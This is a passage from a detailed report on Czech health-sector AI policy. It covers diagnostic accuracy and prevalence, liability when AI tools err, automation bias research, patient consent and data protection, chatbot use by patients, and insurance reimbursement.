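| Patients with the disease | 100 | 10 |
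| Correct flags | 90 | 9 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 50% | 8.3% |

The general formula for the share of flags that are right, known as the positive predictive value, is:

sensitivity × prevalence ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

At the clinic, half of the program's flags are correct. In the general practice, it raises 11 false alarms for each correct one, although it is no less accurate there. To make half of the flags correct at 1% prevalence, the maker would have to raise the specificity to about 99.1% without losing sensitivity. This is usually not possible, because a program that raises fewer alarms also misses more patients.

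Kajzar, on Root.cz, warns that a radiologist who gets many false alarms gets less done and makes more mistakes. A tool that saved work at the specialist clinic could therefore make care worse elsewhere.

Sensitivity and specificity can also vary between places. Many patients at a specialist clinic have advanced disease that is easy to detect, while general practitioners see it at an early stage. Scanners also differ, as does how doctors keep records. Kajzar gives the example of a model trained on patients at American university clinics, which may fail in Czech primary care because habits and demographics are different.

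If hospitals know a tool's sensitivity and specificity and roughly how common the disease is among their patients, they can fairly easily calculate in advance how many of its flags will be wrong. To find out whether the tool is as accurate on their patients as in the maker's studies, they have to test it, which is hard for small hospitals. At 1% prevalence, a test on 1,000 patients includes only about ten with the disease, so one more missed case lowers the measured sensitivity by ten percentage points. Even with 50 sick patients, which requires testing some 5,000, the margin of error around a sensitivity of 90% is about 8 points either way.

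The strongest argument for a common procedure is that hospitals testing the same program in the same way can combine their results and see where it does worse. Hospitals are currently free to choose their own cases and their own definition of a mistake, and results produced that way cannot be combined.

### What the strategy would add

Domácí Politika reports that, under the strategy, health facilities are to choose technologies according to clinical benefit, safety, cost and the protection of patients' data. Clinical benefit and cost were not among the four layers the ministry described in the spring. Including them would be an improvement if the ministry explains how to measure benefit. Shorter reading time, fewer missed tumours and longer survival are all benefits, but they need very different evidence, and a tool can bring one without the others.

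The professional recommendations planned in the strategy could specify which patients a tool is suitable for and what a doctor should do when it flags something. This would partly solve the prevalence problem. For example, if radiologists agreed to use a program only on patients with symptoms, a larger share of its flags would be correct.

The ministry also plans regulatory sandboxes, according to Kajzar on Root.cz, the only source that mentions them. He describes them as safe test environments, supervised by the authorities, where developers can try innovative tools on real data without an excessive administrative burden. The AI Act uses the same term, and the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the data policy think tank FPF, confirms that each member state must have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2027. Kajzar does not explain whether the health ministry wants to run its own sandbox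 or use the national one.

A sandbox would mainly give developers advice and earlier contact with the authorities, and wouldn't replace a CE mark. In July, the European Union extended the AI Act's rules on real-world testing to AI in medical devices, so that makers can test them outside a sandbox. Other laws on testing continue to apply, so a hospital that wants to try an uncertified diagnostic program on patients will still need a clinical investigation.

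Much of the common procedure is still undecided, and the press reports do not name the body that would carry it out. The ministry could set up a central team that tests each tool once and publishes the result, or it could give hospitals a common form and leave the testing to them. With a central test, a small hospital would not have to collect data on 5,000 patients, but the test couldn't show how the tool performs on that hospital's scanner. It would be sensible to examine the maker's documents and studies centrally and keep the local check short. Even then, the ministry would have to decide whether one hospital may rely on another's result and who would pay for the tests.

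In its guideline, the Health Ministry calls regular updates necessary for reliability and safety and asks users to read the maker's notes on each one, but it does not ask hospitals to repeat their tests. If a hospital tests a tool in March and the maker updates it in June, the number of false alarms could change without the hospital knowing. The problem is greater with algorithms that keep learning after installation. In the spring, the ministry still described their clinical use as an unresolved question.

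It is also unclear whether the procedure would apply to tools hospitals already use. If it covers only new purchases, the programs behind the ministry's two-thirds figure could stay in use for years without anyone comparing their results across hospitals.

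## Who is responsible when the tool is wrong

The strategy's principle is that AI assists and a human decides. According to Domácí Politika, the final decision on care is to remain under human oversight, meaning that a person can check and reject what a program proposes. In the post shared by Zdrávko ČR, Vojtěch wrote that health professionals must always remain responsible for decisions about care. Kajzar, on Root.cz, understands the strategy to mean that the doctor is also legally responsible.

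The person who makes a medical decision doesn't always pay the damages if it's wrong. If a hospital radiologist using an AI program misses a tumour, the patient normally sues the hospital, and the program's maker may also be liable. The strategy isn't law, so it can't change who is liable.

### What the law already requires

Section 45 of Act 372/2011 on health services requires providers to deliver care at a proper professional level. In its November 2025 guideline, the Health Ministry writes that this duty applies in full when a provider uses AI. Neither the provider nor its staff can transfer it to a program, which has no legal personality. But the ministry also assigns final responsibility for a decision to the health worker or manager concerned. The Czech word *odpovědnost* means both professional responsibility and liability for damage, and the ministry does not separate the two.

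A provider must follow the correct procedure, known as *lege artis*, but does not have to guarantee that treatment will succeed. Šustek and Šolc (2025) explain in *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* that section 4(5) of the same act requires care to conform to scientific knowledge and recognised medical practice, respect the individual patient, and take account of the circumstances and real possibilities. A wrong diagnosis is therefore not a breach in itself.

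The medical profession largely determines what counts as recognised practice, and it has written few recommendations on AI so far. No Czech provider has to use AI at present, so a hospital without it is not in breach. This could change once specialist societies start recommending particular tools. Šustek and Šolc compare asking a general chatbot about a case to consulting a textbook or a search engine. A doctor may do it, but is fully responsible for relying on a wrong answer.

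The AI Act will add duties for hospitals that use high-risk systems. For medical devices, these duties will apply from August 2028. Hospitals will have to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people, make sure their input data are relevant and representative, and monitor how the system works. They will also have to keep its automatic logs for at least six months. The act has no rules on compensation, but a patient could use a breach of these duties to support a claim. Doležal and Doležal also link these duties to *lege artis* practice. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive that would have made some claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in early 2025.

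### Clinician, provider and maker

An employed doctor rarely compensates the patient directly, because the provider is liable for its employees' conduct and must have insurance. Under the Labour Code, the provider can then recover from a negligent employee at most four and a half times their average monthly earnings. The doctor can still face prosecution for negligent injury or disciplinary proceedings before the medical chamber. General practitioners who run their own surgery are themselves the provider, so the cap does not apply to them.

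The table shows the main grounds for a claim, based on the analysis by Šustek and Šolc.

| Cause of the harm | Legal basis | Who is liable | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor chose, operated or interpreted the program incorrectly | Breach of the standard of care | Provider | There is hardly any settled standard for AI |
| The program was defective | Civil Code, section 2936 | Provider, even if it did nothing wrong | The patient must prove the defect |
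| The program was defective | Civil Code, section 2939 | Maker | The patient must prove the defect |
| The program made an error that the doctor could not recognise | Civil Code, section 2937(1) | Whoever should have supervised it, usually the provider | The provider can avoid liability by proving proper supervision |

Šustek and Šolc expect breaches of the standard of care to be the most common ground for liability and defects to be a rare one. An error is not necessarily a defect. They point out that a car is not defective just because it needs some distance to brake. A program with a declared sensitivity of 90% works as described if it misses one sick patient in ten, but it would be defective if its accuracy suddenly fell well below the declared level. A defect is easier to prove in a certified medical device, because its documentation describes how it should perform.

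Šustek and Šolc treat the case as one of incorrect care if a doctor with the relevant qualifications could have recognised the output as wrong. Otherwise, they would apply section 2937(1), which covers damage that a thing causes by its own nature. Other Czech lawyers argue that this section does not cover things used in treatment itself, so neither patients nor hospitals can be sure that it applies.

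If the section does apply, the hospital has to show that it updated the program, protected it from attack and took other reasonable precautions. This would be difficult for the many facilities without internal rules for AI. A common validation procedure could help, since a hospital that followed it would have records to show a court.

### New rules on defective products

EU Directive 2024/2853 updates the rules on manufacturers' liability and explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026. Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product counts as its manufacturer, which could include a hospital that retrains a purchased program on its own patients' data.

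Patients still have to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If a patient presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the maker refuses. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the patient shows that it is likely.

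The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) calls the directive's presumptions claimant-friendly, while Šustek and Šolc expect the directive to be of limited use for medical AI. Both can be right, because a presumption helps a patient who suspects a faulty update but doesn't make a program's declared error rate a defect.

The Czech transposition is running late. The Ministry of Industry and Trade submitted an amendment to the Civil Code to the government on 23 December 2025. The cabinet approved it only in August 2026 (Mikešová, 2026, *Do občanského zákoníku míří novinka*), which left Parliament less than four months to pass it. It is unclear whether the amendment will take effect on time.

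In epravo.cz's *Problematické aspekty změn v úpravě odpovědnosti za škodu způsobenou vadou výrobku* (2026), the lawyer Jiří Šarmír points out that the bill as submitted presumes a defect if the defendant unlawfully withholds evidence, but doesn't introduce the disclosure duty that the directive requires. He thinks existing court procedure provides no real equivalent. A patient probably couldn't rely on the directive against a private company either, because directives don't normally impose duties on private parties until a state transposes them into national law.

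The directive covers products that makers put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, a date that Rada EU's *Oprava směrnice Evropského parlamentu a Rady (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) moved by one day. A program that a hospital already uses generally stays under the old rules, under which a patient might first have to argue that software is a product. The Czech bill applies only to products marketed after it takes effect, so if it is late, patients may also have to rely on the old rules for programs sold in the meantime.

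### When doctor and program disagree

In its November 2025 guideline, the Health Ministry asks doctors to compare a program's output with their own assessment. If the two agree, the output can serve as confirmation. If they differ, the doctor should consider why, because the program may have detected something the doctor missed or may lack information the doctor has. Professional judgement takes precedence, and a doctor has both the right and the duty to reject a recommendation that seems clinically inappropriate. If the output is inconclusive, for example because it gives several diagnoses similar weight, the ministry suggests a further examination, a specialist's opinion or a comparison with another AI system.

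This is sensible advice, but it assumes the doctor has an opinion before seeing the program's output. The ministry doesn't ask doctors to look at the scan first. A radiologist who opens an image with a red circle already on it can't really make an independent comparison.

The ministry is less consistent about the patient's record. In one passage, it says that if an AI output informs a clinical decision, the record must mention this and include the output, or at least a summary and the name of the system. The record must also always include the health worker's own conclusion. In a later passage, the ministry recommends such a note but doesn't require it, and only if the program significantly influenced the diagnosis. Hospitals should also save the output itself, such as a marked image, if the system allows it.

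Neither passage clearly covers a warning that the doctor rejected. A patient, a court or the hospital would later need a record of that warning, though a doctor could argue that it did not inform the decision and so does not belong in the record. Explaining every false alarm at length would be too much work, but a few words or a choice from a short list ("blood vessel", "old scar") would be enough in most cases.

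### How hospitals report errors

Staff who notice an incident should immediately tell their superior and the hospital's cybersecurity manager. For AI that is a medical device, the ministry advises the cybersecurity manager to consult the medical technology and IT departments and possibly the data protection officer. The ministry does not mention consulting a doctor, so here too IT staff may end up judging medical errors.

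The provider must report serious adverse events involving a medical device to the maker and through the national reporting system run by SÚKL. The maker can then look for the same error elsewhere, and SÚKL can compare reports from several hospitals. The ministry recommends that hospitals keep their own records of less serious errors. It also wants doctors to discuss disputed cases at regular meetings and hospitals to tell the maker what they learn.

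The ministry defines an incident very broadly, including any case in which a program failed to detect a condition it should have recognised. If "should have" applies to every patient with the disease, a hospital that uses a program with 90% sensitivity on 100 sick patients would have about ten incidents, even though the program works as declared. If it applies only to errors beyond the declared rate, nobody can tell whether a single error is an incident. The ministry should ask hospitals to report serious cases individually and count the rest, so that a rise in errors becomes visible.

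### Kajzar's objection

Kajzar, on Root.cz, calls human oversight ethically right but sees a practical dilemma. If an assistant suggests an unusual diagnosis, the doctor needs time and knowledge to check it. Doctors who check every step save no time, but those who trust the output uncritically may gradually lose their own judgement. Kajzar is not against AI, and in *Rozbor české knihy o AI ve zdravotnictví očima praktika* he describes using an electrocardiogram-reading app as a second pair of eyes.

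There is good evidence that doctors trust programs too much, a tendency known as automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with the help of what they were told was an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Very experienced radiologists assessed 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 80% to 20%.

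The radiologists in the experiment knew their mistakes would not harm any patients, so they might be more careful at work. However, a good program makes far fewer errors than the one they used, which could make doctors trust it even more. Experience clearly helped, but not enough to make an instruction to "assess critically" a reliable safeguard.

The evidence on loss of skill is weaker. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to find polyps in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

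A fall of six percentage points is large, especially since the doctors were experienced and the study compared periods of only about three months. But the researchers did not assign patients at random, so differences between the patients or a heavier workload may explain part of the fall. The study is a good reason to monitor skills, but it doesn't prove that AI destroys them. The result also may not apply to reading X-rays.

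Kajzar's other point, that checking saves no time, is not true everywhere. In a Swedish trial, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned about 80,000 women to breast screening with or without AI. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the program rated each mammogram's risk, and most low-risk ones went to only one radiologist. This reduced readings by 44%, and the radiologists found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the other group.

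The trial saved time by removing the second reading where it was least useful, while a radiologist still looked at every image. A general practitioner has no second reader to remove, and checking an unusual diagnosis takes as long as Kajzar describes. His objection is therefore strongest for tools that suggest diagnoses in a small practice, and weakest for screening programs in which hospitals can reorganise the work.

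### The planned standard of due care

According to Kajzar, the ministry plans to address the dilemma with guidelines that define a "standard of due care" for working with AI. The guidelines are meant to explain what guarantees doctors should demand from a software supplier and how far doctors are legally protected.

Such guidelines could reduce the legal uncertainty considerably. They would not bind the courts, but an expert witness would probably refer to them when explaining what a careful doctor should have done. Šustek and Šolc argue that the medical profession itself has to define this standard. This fits with the spring answer from Ministerstvo zdravotnictví (2026), which promised clinical recommendations written with medical experts. A radiologist with 100 images to read and a general practitioner with one unusual suggestion need different rules, so a general text from the ministry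 would not be enough.

The ministry already has one way to define correct care for new methods. Act 373/2011 lets a provider test an unestablished method under a protocol the ministry approves, and following that protocol is a good defence in court. But the ministry has approved only four such projects since 2012, and none directly involved AI. Many AI tools don't need this process because they only modify an existing method.

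The standard will save doctors little time if it only repeats that they must verify every output. To save more, the ministry would have to specify when a shorter check is enough, such as one reading instead of two for low-risk mammograms, and accept that doctors who follow the standard will sometimes miss a disease. The ministry may find this hard to write because it would be admitting in advance that some patients will be harmed.

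A legal standard also cannot preserve doctors' skills by itself. Hospitals could ask doctors to record their own opinion before they see the program's output, or to read some images without AI and compare the results over time. Both measures use some of the time the program saves. The planned standard can therefore define how much checking the law requires, but it can address only part of Kajzar's objection.

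### One lung nodule, two mistakes

Suppose a 60-year-old man has a chest X-ray in a Czech hospital. He has a small nodule in his right lung, partly behind a rib. The AI tool marks nothing, and the radiologist reports no abnormalities. Fourteen months later, another hospital finds advanced cancer.

The court would first ask whether a competent radiologist should have seen the nodule. If so, the radiologist breached the standard of care and the hospital is liable. The program's failure to mark the nodule is no defence, because POSITIV Business & Style (2026) and the ministry both describe such tools as support for the doctor. The man would also have to show that earlier treatment would have helped him.

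If a competent radiologist could not have seen the nodule, there was probably no breach. Section 2937(1) seems to fit, since the doctor could not recognise the program's error. But the man would have received the same clear report without the program, so it is hard to argue that the program caused the harm. His case would be stronger if the hospital had used the program to replace a second radiologist who might have found the nodule.

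The maker is not liable just because its program missed one nodule. The man would need evidence of a defect. For instance, if an older version marked the nodule on the same image, an update may have made the program worse. In that case, both the maker and the hospital could be liable. Such evidence may be hard to find after fourteen months, because the maker may have updated the program again and the AI Act requires logs to be kept for only six months. The hospital should report the case to the maker and SÚKL if the program should have detected the nodule, whether or not the man sues.

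Suppose the program did mark the nodule, but the radiologist took it for a blood vessel and dismissed the warning. The maker is unlikely to be held liable, because its program worked. There is also no obvious device failure to report to SÚKL, although the hospital should discuss the case internally.

The warning does not prove that the radiologist was negligent. If only one in twelve warnings is correct, as in the earlier example of a rare disease, a radiologist who dismisses a warning is usually right. The court has to judge whether this dismissal was reasonable given what the radiologist could see at the time. A note that the mark matched a vessel that looked the same on an older image would be a strong defence. Without a note, the court would see a tumour circled on the image but not mentioned in the report, and the hospital would find it much harder to show that the radiologist had considered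 the warning.

This gives radiologists a reason to order another scan whenever they are in doubt, because dismissing a warning can lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary scan rarely does. If many of them do this, the hospital will spend the time the program saves on extra examinations, and healthy patients will receive more radiation.

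## What patients are told and how their data are protected

The man with the lung nodule may never have learned that a program had read his X-ray. Under the Health Services Act, a hospital may treat patients only with their free and informed consent. The doctor explains the purpose, risks and alternatives, and the patient then agrees or refuses. A hospital can therefore have a duty to tell patients about AI without needing a separate signature for it.

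The Health Ministry relies on this distinction in its November 2025 guideline. If a certified program supports the doctor and the doctor conveys the results, the patient only has to give the usual consent for standard care. But if the program's output is a basis for diagnosis or treatment and is relevant to the result, the patient should hear about it before agreeing to the care. The ordinary consent then covers the use of AI. SÚKL's patient handbook, *Umělá inteligence ve zdravotnictví*, which the ministry wrote with the Czech AI association and a medical society, similarly compares certified AI to other hospital equipment.

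Deciding when to tell patients is harder, because a patient agrees to a chest X-ray before anyone knows whether the program's output will be relevant. A hospital could add a sentence to its general consent form explaining that a program helps to read scans. If the program then marks a nodule and the doctor recommends a biopsy, the doctor can explain what the program found and how reliable such marks are before the patient decides whether to have the biopsy.

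The ministry also asks staff to inform patients appropriately about all known limitations, possible inaccuracies and risks of a system. No doctor could do this fully in a ten-minute appointment, and few patients would want that much detail. The three questions the handbook suggests for patients are a better guide to what they need to know: whether the tool is certified, how it helps them, and who checks the result.

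Neither text explains whether a patient can accept the X-ray but refuse the AI. A radiologist can easily choose not to run a program that marks finished images, but if the AI is built into the scanner, the patient may have to accept it or go elsewhere.

### When patients must agree separately

| Situation | What the patient should learn | Separate consent |
|---|---|---|
| A certified program supports the doctor | That AI was used, if it is relevant to the decision | No |
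| AI deals directly with the patient | That AI provides the service | Yes |
| A doctor uses a device outside its intended purpose | The reasons, risks and possible consequences | Yes, and only in exceptional cases |
| AI records and transcribes a conversation | That it will record, before it starts | The handbook is unclear |
| A hospital tests an uncertified device in a clinical investigation | The purpose, course and risks of the study | Yes |

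The ministry is inconsistent about AI that communicates directly with patients. In one chapter of the guideline, it requires that patients be told about the AI and consent to it, but in the closing rules for staff, it only asks them to tell patients in advance. Under the stricter passage, even a chatbot that gives directions to the X-ray department needs the patient's consent. The ministry does not specify how patients must consent, though, so a patient who keeps typing after reading that a program is answering has arguably consented. For a chatbot that assesses symptoms, the hospital should ask for clearer consent and offer a way to reach a person.

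Consent alone does not allow a doctor to use a device outside its intended purpose. Under section 42 of the Medical Devices Act, the doctor may depart from the instructions only to protect a patient's life or health when there is no suitable alternative, and must record the decision. A hospital therefore can't routinely use software intended for adults on children, even if their parents consent. A doctor might be able to justify using it for one badly injured child at night if there is no suitable alternative.

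SÚKL's handbook tells patients that the doctor must warn them before making a voice recording and that they have a right to comment. It does not explain whether the doctor may still record if a patient objects. The Civil Code generally forbids recording a person's private life without permission, so a doctor should treat an objection as a refusal and take notes in the usual way.

### The dispute over a duty to inform

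The ministry's guideline is advisory, so any legal duty to tell patients about AI must come from another source. Doležal and Doležal (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, conclude that patients have a right to know about the use of AI and to understand its role in clinical decisions. They derive this right from informed consent, though they acknowledge that no law yet states it explicitly.

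The conclusion is plausible because doctors already have to explain the nature and risks of a procedure, and if a program's mistake could change the diagnosis, its use is arguably part of both. But doctors don't tell patients which laboratory analyser or textbook they relied on, although these can also be wrong. The ministry's test of relevance is a reasonable compromise, since it would require a hospital to mention a program that replaces a second radiologist but not software that shortens a scan.

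The AI Act will require that people be told when a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for emergency triage, is involved in decisions about them. Its right to an explanation also covers these systems. Neither provision covers a program that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. From December 2027, patients will have an express right to know when a program helps triage them in an emergency department, but whether they are told that a program reads their X-ray will still depend on the general rules on consent.

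A patient who was not told about the AI would not automatically win compensation either. The man with the nodule would have to show that the missing information caused his harm, but he would very likely still have had the chest X-ray if he had known that a program would help read it. His case would be stronger if he had paid for a second opinion from a human and received a program's output instead.

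### Health data under the GDPR

Consent to care is different from consent to the processing of personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing health data unless an exception in Article 9 applies. One exception covers care by professionals bound by confidentiality, so a hospital can have a program analyse a patient's scan for that patient's treatment without asking for consent under the GDPR. Consent would also be a poor legal basis, because the patient could withdraw it at any time, while the hospital has to keep medical records. The hospital must still explain in its privacy notice what it does with the data and who receives them.

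The GDPR also requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people at high risk, particularly large-scale processing of health data. In the assessment, the hospital describes how it will process the data and why it needs to, assesses the risks to patients, and lists its safeguards. If a high risk remains, the hospital must consult the Office for Personal Data Protection before it starts processing. A single doctor's patient records do not normally count as large-scale, but a general practitioner who introduces a new AI tool may still need an assessment if the tool is likely to put patients at high risk.

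According to the Health Ministry, the provider or whoever commissions the project normally carries out this assessment. The supplier has to help, since only the supplier knows where its servers are and how long it stores recordings. But the hospital can't simply file the supplier's assessment, because the risk also depends on which staff have access and which other systems the hospital connects.

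Hospitals that buy the same program may each have to answer many of the same questions. The ministry could save them much of this work with a common template that leaves only the local details to fill in. In the spring, it was still developing guidance on the subject.

### A cloud service the hospital has approved

In its November 2025 rules, the Health Ministry bars staff from entering patients' or employees' personal data into "public, unverified or cloud" AI systems. Staff may use only systems that the data protection officer, the IT department and the cybersecurity manager have approved.

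A hospital might buy a dictation service that runs on the supplier's servers, and a doctor might use it to dictate a discharge report. All three have approved the service. The contract allows the supplier to process recordings only on the hospital's instructions and requires it to keep them in the EU and delete them after transcription. This use complies with the rule on approved systems but breaks the ban as written, because the ban's use of "or" means that running in the cloud is enough to break it.

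The ministry probably meant to ban only cloud systems that the hospital has not approved. The guideline also covers AI "provided as a service", which would be odd if staff could never use such a service with patient data. A total ban would also conflict with existing practice, since NCEZ's 2025 survey found that the cloud was the most common way of deploying AI, at 25.3% (again probably a share of answers). The GDPR allows cloud services but requires a suitable contract, adequate security and, if data leave the EU, additional safeguards.

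However, a hospital that copies the sentence into its internal rules would forbid its doctors to use a service it pays for, so it should add "unless the hospital has approved them".

The hospital's approval also covers only the use it assessed. If the doctor pastes the finished report into the same supplier's free chatbot to shorten it, she is entering patient data into a public system. Deleting the patient's name may not be enough, because a rare disease, an age and a village can together identify someone. If the supplier wants to train its own model on the recordings, it is no longer acting only on the hospital's behalf, and both it and the hospital need a legal basis for the new purpose.

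### Using patients' data to train AI

Training a model on health data is a secondary use, meaning a use for purposes other than the patient's own care. The Health Ministry writes that secondary use is allowed only under conditions set by law, particularly on anonymisation, security and a defined purpose. It has postponed the detailed rules until the European Health Data Space (EHDS) is fully in place.

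The Czech e-health law, Act 325/2021, mainly governs how providers share records safely. An amendment in force since January 2026 extended the planned exchange network to patients, insurers and social services, according to *Elektronizace zdravotnictví* (2025), a chapter of a policy document published on the national health information portal (NZIP). Novinky's *Digitalizace zdravotnictví by mohla být schválena do Vánoc, věří Vojtěch* (2026) reported in mid-2026 that the ministry was about to send out another amendment for comment. Vojtěch hoped that Parliament would pass it by the end of the year and that it would apply from 2027.

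The EHDS will have more influence on AI training, but it takes effect in stages.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | The regulation came into force, with most duties postponed |
| 26 March 2027 | General provisions |
| 26 March 2029 | Secondary use of most types of data; exchange of patient summaries and electronic prescriptions |
| 26 March 2031 | Secondary use of the remaining types, such as genomic and clinical trial data; exchange of images, laboratory results and discharge reports |

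The Czech AI strategy runs through 2029, so the European rules on secondary use of health data will apply only in its last nine months. Until then, developers' access to data depends on the GDPR, Czech law and the data holder's conditions.

A university team might, for example, want to use national registry data to predict which heart patients will return to hospital within a month of discharge. From March 2029, it would apply for a permit from a health data access body, an authority that each EU member state must set up. The authority normally has three months to decide. The European Health Data Space (EHDS) regulation expressly allows the data to be used for training algorithms, including those in medical devices. It bans some other uses, such as advertising or raising a person's insurance premium.

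The team would receive anonymised data unless it could show that this was not enough. In that case, it could work with pseudonymised data, in which a code replaces each patient's identity. It would do so on a secure system and could take away only results that contain no personal data. This condition would be hard to meet for the trained model, because some models memorise parts of their training data. If the team wanted doctors to use the model on patients, it would also have to follow the rules for medical devices.

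Patients don't have to consent to this use, but they can opt out without giving a reason. This protects their choice and leaves far more data available than a system based on consent. Opt-outs could still distort the results. If many people with a psychiatric diagnosis opted out, for instance, a model might be less accurate for that group.

The Institute of Health Information and Statistics (ÚZIS) manages the national registries. According to NZIP, its information system will be the main Czech node for sharing data with the European space. ÚZIS (2022) had already based access on how sensitive the data are. For example, anyone may use unmodified data on medical equipment or bathing water, while other datasets must be modified before publication.

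Anonymising data takes more than deleting names and birth numbers. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Pseudonymised data don't meet this test, because someone can still link the code that replaces a patient's name to the patient.

A record with sex, date of birth and village identifies almost everyone in a village of 500 people, even without a name. If ages are spread evenly over 80 years, there are 2 × 80 × 365 = 58,400 combinations of sex and date of birth. The chance that anyone else in the village shares a given inhabitant's combination is then 499 ÷ 58,400, or less than 1%. In Prague, which has about 1.4 million people, around 24 share each combination.

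If ÚZIS released only the year of birth, about three people in the village would share each combination. If it also replaced the village with the region, the group would be much larger. The heart team would lose little, but a team studying newborns would lose essential information, because a difference of a few days matters at that age. It would probably need pseudonymised data, which come with stricter conditions.

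### What the strategy promises

The clear rules on patients' data that Vojtěch announced in the post shared by Zdrávko ČR have little substance so far. Domácí Politika reports only one specific provision, which makes data protection a criterion for choosing a technology, and this adds nothing to what the GDPR already requires. The first action plans are to focus on methods, payment rules, education and data infrastructure. They don't list data protection separately, although the ministry could include it under methods.

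The most useful additions would be a template for impact assessments, a corrected rule on cloud systems, a standard sentence for informing patients about AI, and a model contract clause on whether suppliers may train AI on hospital data. These modest additions require no new law and would also shorten the long contract negotiations that Gřunděl described.

The planned regulatory sandboxes need their own rule on patient data. Kajzar does not explain on Root.cz whether the real data in them would be anonymous or whether patients could refuse to let their data be used. Processing personal data in a sandbox still requires a legal basis under the GDPR.

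Robert Hejzák, chair of the National Association of Patient Organisations, sets a higher standard in SÚKL's handbook, where he writes that patients must always know what is happening to their data and who is responsible for a decision. To find this out now, a patient would have to read the hospital's privacy notice, ask which AI tools it uses, and perhaps look up the suppliers' contracts in the Register of Contracts.

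### Patients who ask a chatbot

Many people share health information with AI without going through a hospital. In October 2026, the Health Ministry reported that almost a third of Czech adults, and about half of young adults, had used generative AI in connection with mental health or emotional problems in the past month. A third of adults would be nearly three million people.

The ministry published the figure in a post about the Prague Forum on AI and Mental Health but didn't include the survey's sample or questions. The phrase "in connection with" could cover both someone who once asked how to sleep better before an exam and someone who discusses suicidal thoughts with a chatbot every night, so the figure doesn't show how many people use AI in place of a therapist. It is still a good reason to study the subject. Prime Minister Andrej Babiš said at the forum that the state needs to understand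 better how people really use these tools. In a post shared by Zdrávko ČR, Vojtěch warned of risks, especially for children and young people, and said that AI must not replace professional care.

Health-related use of large language models goes well beyond mental health. Volný and Gřunděl (2026) write in *Large language models in healthcare* that patients and clinicians increasingly use these models for health purposes, whether or not they are certified as medical devices.

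The patient handbook recommends chatbots for explaining medical terms, summarising long reports, translating, and preparing questions for the doctor. It advises against using them to make a diagnosis without seeing a doctor, to start treatment, or to change or stop medication. In a life-threatening situation, it advises patients to call 155 or 112 and not wait for a chatbot's answer. Brejlová reports that the ministry's new AI portal also covers the dangers of self-diagnosis.

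The handbook explains the risks of chatbots well. A chatbot can invent a study, and it cannot examine the patient. It can also agree too readily with a mistaken belief, or frighten a healthy person by listing many possible illnesses. The handbook points out that even a product presented as a health assistant, such as ChatGPT Health, is not a certified medical device. It is less reliable on the use of AI in hospitals. It cites the ministry's February survey for a share in radiology of more than 89%, but the figure in the ministry's slides is 82.9%.

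The handbook tells patients not to enter sensitive data into an ordinary chatbot, but it also suggests using one to summarise medical reports, which consist mostly of sensitive data. To resolve this, it asks patients to remove their name, birth number, date of birth and address first, including from photographs. This reduces the risk, but the chatbot company may still be able to link the report to the user's account. The GDPR does not stop patients from sharing their own records, but a doctor who pasted the same report into the same chatbot would break the ministry's rules for staff.

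The handbook's largest gap is mental health. It describes specialised tools that can detect anxiety or a worsening mood, but gives no specific advice to people who talk to a general chatbot about their problems. It could explain when to stop and call a crisis line, why a chatbot's agreement is not a sign of good judgement, and what parents should watch for.

According to the handbook, patients may bring a chatbot's answer to the doctor as long as they treat it as the start of a conversation and don't press for a particular examination. Kajzar writes on Root.cz that doctors should be able to explain to patients why their AI assistant was wrong. Explaining this takes time in a short appointment, but a printout of the chatbot's answer can show the doctor what the patient is afraid of.

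Vojtěch's answer to unreliable advice is the national health information portal, NZIP. In a post shared by Zdrávko ČR on 1 November, he said he wanted people to find clear, expert-checked information in one place. But NZIP (2025) reported 44% fewer visits from Google and linked the fall to the AI summaries above Google's search results. International studies found declines of 34–46% in the share of users who click through to a website. Other changes may have contributed to the fall in visits. Some readers may still get the portal's information through the summaries, but in Google's wording, which the portal's editors have not checked.

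## How AI tools would be paid for from public health insurance

Hospitals have to buy certified AI software. Czech insurers pay for only one AI-based service, the screening of diabetic patients for eye damage, according to a 2026 interview in POSITIV Business & Style. Providers have to fund other tools themselves. The ministry wants the strategy to change this, but it has left the payment rules to the action plans.

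### Points, crowns and the yearly decree

Insurers pay for much outpatient care by the procedure. The ministry keeps a list of procedures, Decree 134/1998, and gives each one a number of points. In a separate reimbursement decree, issued every year, it sets the value of a point in crowns. The basic calculation is:

payment = number of points × value of one point

The Czech Medical Chamber (Česká lékařská komora) noted that the draft decree for 2026 set a base value of CZK 0.98 per point for some outpatient specialties. At that value, a 500-point procedure brings in CZK 490, before any limits on a provider's total income.

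The list also puts procedures into categories. Under the general rules published by the Health Ministry, insurers pay for category P in full, for category W under certain conditions (usually a medical reason), and for category Z only if the insurer agrees. Putting a new AI procedure in category Z would give insurers the most control over it, but two patients with the same disease could then get different decisions from their insurers.

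For acute inpatient care, hospitals are instead paid a base rate multiplied by the casemix, which is the sum of a hospital's cases weighted by how costly each type usually is (NZIP, 2026). A hospital therefore receives the same amount for a patient with pneumonia whether or not an AI tool helped to read the chest X-ray. Some items, such as expensive drugs that only specialised centres give, are not included in the casemix.

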